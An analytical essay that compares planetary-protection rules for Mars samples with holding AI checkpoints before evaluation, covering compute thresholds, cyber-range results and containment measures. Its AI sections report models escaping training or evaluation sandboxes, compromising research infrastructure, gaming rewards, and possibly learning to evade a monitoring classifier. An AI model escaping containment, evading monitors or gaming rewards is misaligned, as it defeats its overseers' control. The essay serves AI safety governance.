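A checkpoint's source is its training run. A developer could give the checkpoint a provisional class based on how much computation the run used, on how smaller models of the same design performed, or on tests of the previous model.

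Computation is the easiest to check. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments in training

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model would fall below that threshold, but training it on twice as much text would put it above. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can do the calculation before training starts, and an outsider with the same figures will get the same answer. But the total doesn't depend on whether the model learned from computer code or poetry, and better training methods let later models do more with the same computation.

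A developer can estimate more directly what a given amount of computation will produce by training several small models, plotting their loss against computation and extending the curve to the big run. This often predicts the loss well, but dangerous abilities can improve much more abruptly than loss does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. On one of them, The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview 22, a moderate improvement. But Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it.

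A forecaster who slightly misjudges a model's reliability on single steps can be badly wrong about the whole attack. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all 32 steps with probability p³². That is about 3 percent when p is 90 percent, and about 38 percent when p is 97 percent.

Classing a checkpoint by its predecessor is the most natural method, because most new models are improved versions of older ones. Developers have combined this method with measures of training computation to decide how long a test result stays valid. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 included a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model needed comprehensive testing. Triggers included a fourfold rise in effective computation, which accounts for better training methods, and six months of accumulated fine-tuning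 and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing again after a sixfold rise in effective computation or three months of fine-tuning. Both rules rest on the assumption that a model's abilities will not change dangerously within those limits.

### Claude Opus 4 and the hazard Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic treated uncertainty in nearly the same way as COSPAR when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025. All its earlier models had been at level 2. Fortune (2025) notes that the company loosely modelled these levels on the US biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles. Level 3 brought stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and against use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

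Under the policy, a model needed the higher level if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company worried that a novice terrorist might use the model to make a far more destructive weapon. "We can't rule it out", he said. Anthropic did rule out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3, and kept the option of relaxing the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

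Like COSPAR, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for containment. But it had already tested Opus 4, which Kaplan told TIME was better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic based its decision on incomplete tests of the model itself, whereas COSPAR assigns a sample's category before anyone has the sample.

The predecessor did influence when Anthropic prepared. Anthropic's tests of that model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had found that ASL-3 was unnecessary, but the company saw a real possibility that models in the near future would need it. Anthropic says that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before they were needed. This was a sensible use of a forecast, because a wrong one would have meant having some safeguards ready too soon, using a little extra computing, and blocking some legitimate questions by mistake.

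### What the companies' current policies do

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, a change it announced in February (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), moves its notes on the safety levels to an appendix. Much of the main text now concerns Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks from its models, and outside review of those reports. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review since April, and it approves the choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, values the added transparency but points out that the system still relies largely on self-reporting. A report can deal with the particulars of each model better than a fixed level can, but it takes time to write, and with a fixed level staff know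 immediately how to handle a model that nobody has assessed yet.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Critical threshold matters more for new checkpoints because they exist long before deployment. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed the framework as the foundation of its approach and added a second document to cover EU and California law (OpenAI, 2026).

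In August OpenAI faced much the same problem with a forthcoming model, Astra, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. After preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out Critical capability" in cybersecurity, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls to match. A model is Critical in this field if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The announcement followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by a different unreleased OpenAI model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were once hypothetical.

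The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels for several kinds of danger. The company looks for early warnings that a model is approaching one of these levels, so that it can respond before the model reaches it. All three companies therefore classify a model mainly by testing it. Facts about the model's origin help them decide when to test, but have much less bearing on how staff should treat it until the results arrive.

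### When the predecessor is a poor guide

A developer could fill that gap by giving an untested checkpoint the same class as its predecessor. This would have worked for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the security company Irregular found only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at offensive cyber tasks (*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

Basing GPT-6 Astra's hazard category on the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not have worked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

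AISI found an even sharper difference on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range simulates a company network whose design had passed a security review, and that the testers planted no route into it. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

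Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. If Sol also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could plausibly have been as high as 22 percent. A model with that rate would succeed on all 12 attempts less than once in ten million sets of 12 attempts.

The test conditions did favour the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released model. These conditions matter less for an untested checkpoint, which may not have working safeguards yet. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

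AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). So the people who built the range also misjudged how soon a model would beat it, even though they had tested the earlier models themselves.

The two Astra models performed alike, and Sol is a more distant relative, from an earlier generation and with a different name in OpenAI's range. Someone could therefore still defend classing by kinship for close relatives. But differences can appear even between checkpoints of a single model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That gap proves little, because with so few attempts two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter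 of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

If the predecessor was dangerous, the developer should treat the new checkpoint as at least equally dangerous until tests show otherwise. A predecessor that tested as harmless is much weaker evidence of safety, because the new training run was meant to make the model more capable. In COSPAR's terms, a harmless predecessor is not enough for the "yes" that would lift restrictions on the new checkpoint.

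### Could any fact count as a sufficient "yes"?

For a checkpoint, a sufficient "yes" would have to be a fact about its origin that rules out every serious hazard without a test. Small scale is the most promising candidate. A model with a million weights that predicts rainfall cannot plan a cyberattack, so it does not need a containment laboratory. A limit on computation is hard to set because it becomes less safe as training methods improve, while the evidence from Tavi's heating does not weaken with time. If training efficiency doubled every year, after three years a run just below a fixed limit would produce a model that had once needed eight times as much computation.

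The gap between the best models and those anyone can download also gives some idea of how quickly abilities spread to cheaper systems. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its internal tests, and its later measurements showed narrower gaps. It cautions that these figures do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Any exemption for small models should therefore have an expiry date. It should also exclude small models trained to imitate the answers of a much larger one, because they can acquire abilities beyond what their own training computation would lead us to expect.

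Narrow training data is a less reliable basis for a "yes". A model trained only on chess games will not help anyone make a weapon, but one trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses is just as narrow and could be dangerous because of that focus. The developer has to show that the data leave out everything hazardous, which is very hard for a general model. Suppose one fragment in 10,000 of a 10-trillion-fragment collection concerns dangerous biology, and a filter removes 99 percent of those. About 10 million hazardous fragments remain, roughly as much text as 75 books. The model might also infer some of the missing information or find it with a search tool.

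The clearest "yes" is for a checkpoint whose weights are an exact copy of one that has already passed its tests. The copy needs no new hazard category, provided that staff give it the same tools and permissions. This exemption is safe but covers very few checkpoints, since any further training produces different weights.

COSPAR's questions can clear a sample because they deal with one broad kind of hazard, living things, and all known life needs water, energy and carbon. The hazards of a capable model have no such shared requirement. For example, a cyberattack takes skill with software, while manipulating people takes very little of that skill. Each hazard does require some ability that the model might lack, but finding out whether a large general-purpose model lacks it usually takes testing.

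### Containing by default

If origin can rarely clear a large checkpoint, the developer has to choose how to treat it before the tests. The case for containment is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Holding a harmless model wastes some time, whereas using a dangerous one too freely may cause harm that nobody can undo. If holding costs c, and would prevent a harm of size H that otherwise has probability p, then holding is worthwhile when

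p × H > c

If a week's delay costs $5 million and the harm would be $10 billion, holding the checkpoint is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. Both dollar figures are invented, and the developer knows least about the probability and size of the harm. But it would need very strong evidence to put the probability below that threshold for a new model that is more capable than any it has tested.

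Critics can object that a long training run may save hundreds of checkpoints, almost all of them harmless. A rule that stops engineers from using any of them could delay repairs to a faulty run or hold back a model that would help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. People also tend to stop respecting a precaution that never seems to matter, as the manager of NASA's lunar laboratory did before the first sample arrived.

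The rule is a real burden only for the few checkpoints that staff want to use, since most saved copies stay on a disk until someone deletes them. The number of checkpoints is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. The delay to defenders is a stronger objection, but it is mainly a reason to test faster, since a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

COSPAR's 2026 rules for spacecraft going to icy worlds offer a workable compromise. They put these missions in a strict category by default, but a team can move to a lighter one by showing that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching a place warm enough for Earth microbes within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. COSPAR notes that, for the JUICE mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede, scientists calculated that surface material would need at least 7,000 years to reach such a place below the surface.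 Such bodies previously had their own provisional category, which COSPAR's panel dropped because many people found it unclear and difficult to apply.

A developer could likewise place every checkpoint from its large training runs in the restricted class and write down the exemptions in advance. Only exact copies of tested checkpoints and models below a size limit would be exempt, and the developer would revise that limit every few months. Staff would have to wait for the tests before using any other checkpoint.

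## Containing a returned sample

A restricted sample has to travel from a dusty planet to a sealed laboratory without any of the dust escaping on Earth. Rock is easier to contain because a rover can seal it in a tube, but dust settles on the tube, the rover and anything that later touches them, so engineers have to account for every exposed surface.

COSPAR's rule for containing a returned sample is to break the chain of contact with the body it came from. The rule covers the sample and any hardware that an unsterilised particle from that body has reached. Under NASA's technical standard for planetary protection, a mission can contain them, sterilise them, or keep them away from Earth and the Moon.

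### Leaving Mars clean

NASA and ESA worked out a full sequence for returning the Perseverance tubes before Congress ended the funding. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (Schuerger, Schwendner and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 version. A lander collects the sealed tubes and loads them into a container with a particle-tight lid, working inside an enclosure much like a cleanroom to keep dust off the container's exterior. A small rocket then carries the container into orbit around Mars and releases it. The chain of contact ends here because later spacecraft touch only the container's clean outer surface. After 30 to 70 sols (Martian days), an orbiter catches the container and seals it in a second vessel, inside the capsule that will land on Earth.

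The lid has to hold back particles but not gas. *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a European Science Foundation report by twelve experts, commissioned by ESA, says that a gastight seal would be harder to build and monitor, and that the sensors that monitor a seal are often less reliable than the seal itself. Suppose that one container in 1,000 leaks and that the sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 100. A thousand flights would produce one real leak and about ten false alarms. Each false alarm could mean losing a good sample, because COSPAR advises abandoning a sample if its containment is in doubt and nobody can sterilise it. The experts still favoured a leak sensor as a backup to a proven seal. They also thought that engineers could build a reliable detector for tiny meteoroids, which might puncture the spacecraft on the way home.

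### Sunlight as a backup

If the enclosure failed, dust could reach orbit on the container or the rocket and drift onto the orbiter. Schuerger's team, which included staff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tested whether the Sun's ultraviolet light would sterilise this dust. They dried spores or cells of four hardy microbes, two bacteria and two fungi, in thin layers on small aluminium plates and put them in a vacuum chamber in Florida, at 15°C or 37°C, under a lamp that matched the ultraviolet light in Mars orbit. Eight hours under the lamp counted as one sol. Few or no microbes died on plates shielded from the lamp in the same chamber, so the light caused nearly all the deaths on the exposed plates.

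One sol of exposure killed more than 99.99 percent of the microbes of every species. The team put about 120 million spores of the bacterium *Bacillus pumilus* on the plates and recovered only 100. However, some microbes survived on 16 to 50 percent of the plates, depending on the species. In a longer experiment, with about a million spores per sample, every *B. pumilus* sample was sterile after one sol, but about 10 percent of the samples of the fungus *Aspergillus fumigatus* still grew after 12 sols. The fungus's spores have thick walls and a protective pigment, and they form clumps in which the spores on top shade the ones below.

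The team then covered some plates with a filter of artificial Mars dust to imitate grains up to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. Under the dust, the fungus died about eleven times more slowly and the bacterium about seven times more slowly.

Schuerger and colleagues estimated how long it would take to leave one survivor in a trillion, a common standard for sterilising medical devices. They couldn't measure this with a million spores, so they extrapolated from half an hour of exposure. For the fungus, they calculated 2 hours in direct light and 22 hours under dust. These figures are too low, because some of the fungus in the longer experiment survived 96 hours of direct light. The trend from the first half-hour mostly reflects the deaths of exposed spores, so it underestimates the time needed to kill the shaded ones, which survive longest. The team's other estimate for the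 fungus, 20 to 24 sols, fits the evidence better and is still shorter than the container's planned stay in orbit.

But even 70 sols in orbit would not guarantee that sunlight reaches every surface. Nobody controls the direction of the container's spin, so one end could stay in shadow, and the team estimates that it would take about six months to be sure of sterilising all of it. Loose particles do not shade themselves, so sunlight is a useful second defence against drifting dust, but it can't replace the clean enclosure. The results also apply to Mars only if Martian microbes are no tougher than these four species.

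### Landing and transport

The orbiter releases the capsule near Earth and steers away, because the orbiter itself may carry dust. Under NASA's standard, missions are to assess how likely exposed hardware is to miss Earth and the Moon for 100 years.

NASA's design for returning the Perseverance samples used a capsule with no parachute. The capsule would have fallen onto flat desert in Utah, with material around the sample vessels to absorb the shock. Parachutes can fail, so the vessels would have had to survive a fall without one anyway. In 2004, the parachutes on NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried particles of the solar wind, never opened. The capsule hit the Utah desert at about 310 kilometres an hour and broke open. The switches that should have sensed it slowing down in the atmosphere had been designed backwards, and the backup switches had the same fault.

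A break-up high in the atmosphere would be worse in one respect than a hard landing, which would leave most of the material in one place. The break-up could scatter material over a wide area, though very thinly.

Staff then have to find the capsule, pack it in another container and take it to the laboratory. The European Science Foundation's experts warned that handling and transport could lead to an accidental release, although ESA had not asked the foundation to study human error. They advised keeping human contact with the sample to a minimum.

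### A laboratory that protects both sides

The same experts recommended that laboratories treat Mars samples as Risk Group 4 from the start. The World Health Organization uses this class for germs, such as Ebola, that cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. Laboratories already handle an unidentified germ this way if it kills many of the people it infects.

Low air pressure around a sample, as in Apollo's laboratory, protects people but draws contamination from Earth towards the sample. Engineers can reduce this conflict with a double-walled cabinet. They fill the inside with clean gas and keep the gap between the walls at a lower pressure than either the inside or the room. Gas that leaks through either wall then flows into the gap, and pumps draw it out through filters.

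Someone still has to decide how clean the cabinet must be. According to *Planning considerations related to contamination control* (2025), material from Earth can be mistaken for Martian material or hide a Martian signal. The paper notes that Perseverance collected the samples under strict contamination limits, but that nobody had yet set limits for the samples after they reach Earth.

NASA has tightened its rules on timing since Apollo's last-minute approvals. A restricted mission must now propose a timetable for its laboratory when it applies for a category, and must document that the laboratory is ready before the samples return.

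China's Tianwen-3 laboratory in Hefei will also have to do both jobs. *In search of signs of life on Mars* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the Mars Sample Laboratory. It will combine the highest level of biological containment with a high standard of cleanliness, according to space journalist Leonard David's summary of the paper. The Chinese team expects to find only traces of life that existed billions of years ago. If tests show no danger, staff can convert the biosafety zone into a higher-grade cleanroom, which costs less to run.

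The conversion is sensible if it doesn't happen too early. The mission plans to bring back more than 400 grams of surface material but only several grams from the drill. Finding the surface material harmless would be weak evidence that the drilled material is harmless too, because the drilled material has had more protection from radiation. The laboratory should therefore keep its containment until both have passed testing.

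### Where one in a million comes from

ESA requires that the chance of even a single unsterilised Martian particle entering Earth's environment be no more than one in a million over the 100 years after launch from Mars. The requirement covers particles at least 0.01 micrometres across, including fragments of hardware that was exposed to Martian material. Its exact wording is in *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026), a presentation for COSPAR.

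The figure dates from a 1999 letter by John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer. He chose a level that governments and the public already accepted elsewhere and that was strict enough to reveal design and cost problems early.

The European Science Foundation traced the one-in-a-million figure to a 1973 notice in the US Federal Register, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". The Food and Drug Administration adopted it, apparently without consulting many experts, and other regulators followed, but they applied it to different risks. US agencies often use it for a person's lifetime risk of cancer, while Britain's safety regulator uses it for the risk of dying in a single year, which adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years. Hospitals use the same figure for the chance that a microbe survives on a sterilised surgical instrument, a choice the US guideline describes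 as "strictly arbitrary".

The experts found almost no justification for the number but kept it, because regulators everywhere regard it as the mark of excellent risk management. Stoll reports that a 2025 review for ESA also kept it, calling it "a practical convention".

The experts also wanted engineers to use the best techniques available at reasonable cost, even if a cheaper design would meet the limit. They rejected a stricter form of the precautionary principle, which would have required a mission's supporters to show that it posed no appreciable risk. Nobody could show that for the Mars mission, so the rule would have ended it.

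One in a million is the chance of a release, which is different from the chance of harm:

chance of harm = chance of release × chance that a release causes harm

A particle that escaped from a Mars sample would cause harm only if it carried something alive that could survive on Earth, multiply, spread, and cause disease or displace other species. Experts believed the chance of this was low, but they had no data from which to calculate it. Reviewers could calculate the risk for the solar probe Ulysses, which carried plutonium. They put the chance of an accident that released fuel below 1 in 100,000, and the added cancer risk for the most exposed person after such a release at 1.5 in a million. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk below about 1.5 in 100 billion.

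### Why the particle size shrank

Rummel's letter set the particle size at 0.2 micrometres, in line with the filters that laboratories used to sterilise liquids and air. A workshop that year concluded that the smallest free-living cell would be about 0.25 micrometres across, give or take 0.05.

By 2012 microbiologists had found smaller bacteria. *Pelagibacter ubique*, a common bacterium in seawater, is 0.12 to 0.2 micrometres in diameter. Some bacteria from 120,000-year-old Greenland ice had passed through a 0.1-micrometre filter.

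These discoveries alone would have justified a limit of perhaps 0.1 micrometres. The experts went down to 0.01 because they also considered viruses and gene transfer agents. The smallest known virus measures 0.017 micrometres. Gene transfer agents are virus-like particles, 0.03 to 0.08 micrometres across, that some microbes make. They carry random pieces of the microbe's genes into other microbes, including unrelated ones, without killing them. In principle, Martian genes could therefore enter an Earth microbe even if no Martian cell survived the journey. A particle 0.01 micrometres across has 1/8,000 the volume of one 0.2 micrometres across, so the new limit is much harder to meet.

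The biological case for going so low is weak. A virus can multiply only inside a suitable cell, so a Martian virus would have to either use Earth cells, which it had never evolved alongside, or arrive with a living Martian host. The experts called this risk "almost negligible" but could not show that it was zero.

The report therefore lets engineers who cannot meet the 0.01-micrometre limit design for a larger particle, up to 0.05 micrometres, provided that this is the smallest size achievable at reasonable cost and that independent experts agree. It rules out the release of anything larger under any circumstances. NASA's standard also names 0.01 micrometres, but the planned requirements for its Mars hardware use 0.05, according to Schuerger and colleagues.

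The 2025 review kept both sizes but advised engineers to think more about what carries a microbe. A cell would probably travel on a much larger dust grain, and the grain determines how far the cell drifts and which filters stop it.

### How the figure adds up, and what it hides

Nobody can prove a one-in-a-million limit by testing alone, because 95 percent confidence would require about three million trials without a failure. Engineers have to calculate the figure from smaller parts instead, as in this table of invented numbers.

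| Route to a release | First failure | Second failure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust on the outside | Dust gets past the enclosure: 1 in 1,000 | It reaches Earth unsterilised: 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 in a million |
| Leak | Inner container leaks: 1 in 1,000 | Outer vessel leaks: 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 in a million |
| Hard landing | Capsule hits harder than planned: 1 in 1,000 | Both vessels break: 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 in a million |
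| **Total** | | | **0.9 in a million** |

Engineers multiply the chances within each row, because both failures have to happen, and then add the rows together, because any one route is enough for containment to fail. This mission just meets the target, even though no single part has a failure chance below 1 in 5,000.

But multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1 percent of the faults that open the inner container also open the outer vessel, perhaps because both have seals from the same bad batch. The chance of a leak through both rises from 0.5 to about 10 in a million, and the mission misses its target by a factor of about eleven. Genesis had this kind of fault, with one design error disabling both the main switches and the backups.

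Human error can also dominate the calculated risk. A 1 in 100,000 chance that someone opens a damaged container at the landing site would add 10 in a million to the total risk. The actual chance may be higher, given that a glove ruptured in Apollo's laboratory about a week after the first rock arrived.

The table also leaves out anything that engineers have not thought of. The European Science Foundation conceded that something smaller than 0.01 micrometres might turn out to be dangerous, and recommended regular reviews of the size limit. Sterilisation with heat and radiation destroys the molecules of known life, but the experts warned that it might not reliably kill organisms based on a liquid other than water or an element other than carbon.

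Aviation regulators have a better starting point for such calculations because they can use the accident record of real aircraft. European regulators used it to set an overall limit of one catastrophic failure caused by an aircraft's systems in ten million flight hours. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each one at most once in a billion flight hours. Mars samples have no such record, so the calculation is most useful for comparing designs and finding the weakest part, and much less reliable as a forecast of how often a mission would fail.

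### A requirement in Europe and an option in the United States

The European limit is not a rule of international law. COSPAR's policy calls for missions to break the chain of contact but sets no maximum probability of a release, so China can follow the policy without adopting the limit.

For ESA the limit is a formal requirement, though the agency can adapt its requirements to each mission. The limit has outlasted the mission that prompted it. The *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) still includes a section on restricted returns, although it refers to the joint campaign with NASA as "former".

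NASA requires missions to avoid harmful contamination, and meeting a limit of one in a million is one of the ways they may show that they have done so. NASA applies this limit to each phase of the journey, so the total for a mission with four phases that each just met it could be almost four in a million. ESA's limit covers the whole period.

### Examining samples on the Moon first

Frederick Moxley, a consultant in Idaho, and Anthony Ricciardi, an invasive species expert at McGill University in Montreal, would rather keep untested samples away from Earth. They made their case in the journal *Ambio* on 28 May 2026, according to EarthSky. Under their plan, all extraterrestrial material would go first to a quarantine laboratory on the Moon, which Moxley described to McGill University as "a firewall". Robots would examine the samples there before people decided whether to send them to Earth,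 according to the Israeli science site Hayadan.

Ricciardi and colleagues point out that a species can be harmless at home and destructive in a new place where nothing eats it or competes with it. They also worry about Earth microbes that travel to another world, change there and come back. They cite *Enterobacter bugandensis* as an example of such change. Strains of this bacterium on the International Space Station differ genetically from those on Earth, though nobody has shown that this makes them especially dangerous.

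The strongest argument for the plan is that the protection provided by distance does not depend on a fault calculation. A torn glove or a dropped container on the Moon would not release anything into Earth's ecosystems. The plan would therefore help most with human error, which is hardest to account for in such calculations.

However, a laboratory on the Moon would need power, communications and robots that keep working with nobody nearby to repair them. If a robot jammed, scientists might be unable to open the sample or destroy it safely. Getting the sample there would also be harder than bringing it straight to Earth, partly because the Moon has no atmosphere to slow a capsule. Scientists would have far fewer instruments there, and access to the best instruments is one of the main reasons for bringing samples back. If the tests missed a hazard, the sample would still come to Earth.

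The plan also conflicts with current rules, which protect the Moon as well as Earth. If the Moon laboratory had to meet the same limits as one on Earth, much of the extra spending would bring little benefit. If space agencies relaxed the limits there, they might have to quarantine astronauts returning from the Moon. The plan even covers Moon rock, which COSPAR lets missions bring back without restriction.

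Moxley and Ricciardi have not published an engineering design, budget or schedule for a laboratory on the Moon. Tianwen-3 should return around 2031, so the laboratory could realistically serve only later missions.

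## Holding a checkpoint before it has been evaluated

A pre-evaluation hold is the period in which a checkpoint exists but staff may not yet use it for ordinary work. If the hold starts only when training ends, it may start too late, because engineers may let a new AI model write code and use tools while they are still training it. It is easier for a space agency to know when contact with a Mars rock can begin, because the rock lies inert in its tube until the tube leaks or somebody opens it.

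### When contact begins

The first phase of training involves the least contact, because the model only predicts text. The main risk is that someone steals a checkpoint or runs a copy elsewhere.

Contact begins with reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which software rewards the model for completing tasks. Each task takes place in an environment, a simulated workplace where the model can run code, open files and use other tools. The weights change after every batch of attempts, so the model that acts on Friday differs slightly from the one that acted on Monday, and nobody may have evaluated either. Models in development may also not have completed their safety and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They may therefore be able to do a great deal before that training is finished.

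According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026, the kill switch failed, and the company then paused training of its most powerful models. A hold that started at the end of training would not have covered that model.

Training can also create the hazard, whereas a rock doesn't become more dangerous in storage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. They then tested it in scenarios where another AI model faked the results of every action, so its actions had no real effects. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and attack the simulated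 systems outside. Before this training, the same model did not behave nearly as badly.

Such changes can happen quickly. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. An evaluation from the previous week might no longer have applied to the model. But Anthropic could go back to a copy from before the problem, and a laboratory contaminated with Martian dust can't be restored that way.

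Evaluating a checkpoint is also a form of contact with it. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and the tests may reward persistence in getting around obstacles. The Hugging Face breach happened during evaluations of this kind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A hold has to permit testing, since testing is how it ends, but a developer should treat the first tests as carefully as a laboratory treats the opening of a sample tube.

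People also come into contact with models long before release. By August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, which the company called Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Outsiders may also have access. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had recorded observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, about seven weeks before the model's release.

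Apollo 11 had the same problem with timing, because the capsule vented into the air before the crew reached their isolation trailer. To avoid this, a developer needs its strictest containment in place before reinforcement learning begins. It can then relax the limits as test results come in, and tighten them again if further training changes the model substantially.

### Limits on people, networks, copies and tests

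A hold can limit who may run the checkpoint. This protects against an insider who wants to misuse the model and a well-meaning engineer who connects it to something important too soon. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. Restricting programs matters because an AI agent with the right permissions can start a model as easily as an employee can. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

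The main drawback is that fewer people look for faults, so testing takes longer. A developer also has to decide whether to count contractors as staff, since they talk to models to provide feedback for training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons questions were off for 133 million contractor exchanges over 11 months. That figure includes all the exchanges, and very few of them may have been about biology, but it shows how large a group a rule about "staff" could miss.

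Limits on network and tool access protect outside systems from the model. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. For cyber evaluations, the company asks outside partners to use a sandbox that has no internet access and connects only to the model, and to check that setup before every evaluation.

These limits can make a test misleading. If a model does poorly without its usual tools, a developer that trusts the result will give it too much freedom. When a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete it and may stray outside the exercise, so Anthropic advises evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution.

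Anthropic concluded from incidents in its own evaluations that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence. It added a classifier, an automated filter that watches for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the filter flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The version used in training needed changes, because a model could learn to evade the filter instead of learning to stay inside its environment.

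Anthropic recommends telling a model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it *has no* internet access. If a model is told it has no access and this turns out to be false, it may mistake a real website for part of the simulation. The instruction not to use the internet remains clear whether or not the barrier works.

Limits on copying protect against theft, which is the hardest failure to reverse. A space agency could try to sterilise a spill, but nobody can recall a stolen file from everyone who has received it. The developer can make it slow to move a copy out of the building. Banning copies altogether would be impractical, because the training software has to save them and a large model runs on many machines at once. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. If the connection out of the building carries at most 10 megabytes a second,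 a thief needs 200,000 seconds to send out the whole file, which gives security staff more than two days to notice. The same cap would slow down legitimate transfers to another data centre, so engineers would need to exempt those and prevent a thief from using the exemption.

Outside evaluators don't need a copy of the checkpoint. METR examined Mythos 5.2 by sending requests through an interface while the weights stayed with the developer. This protects the weights but limits evaluators to what the interface allows.

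The developer can also forbid staff to use a checkpoint to build its own tests. A checkpoint that writes the tasks, repairs the testing software or grades the answers could weaken its own evaluation, either deliberately or because its blind spots also affect its work on the tests. The drawback is that researchers have to do without their best coding model at a busy time and use the previous model, which they have already evaluated.

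An absolute ban would go too far, though, because the new model may be the best available tester of its own sandbox. Anthropic asks evaluation partners to have the model first look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one, and the model is instructed to stop and report if it gets out. Engineers can check and close any escape route the model finds, but its report that there is no way out is much weaker evidence, because nobody has established that the model is honest.

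The developer could let the checkpoint attack its test environment but keep it away from the scoring. Documents that depend on the scores need similar care. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment. This does little harm unless people count the review as independent approval instead of one more set of comments.

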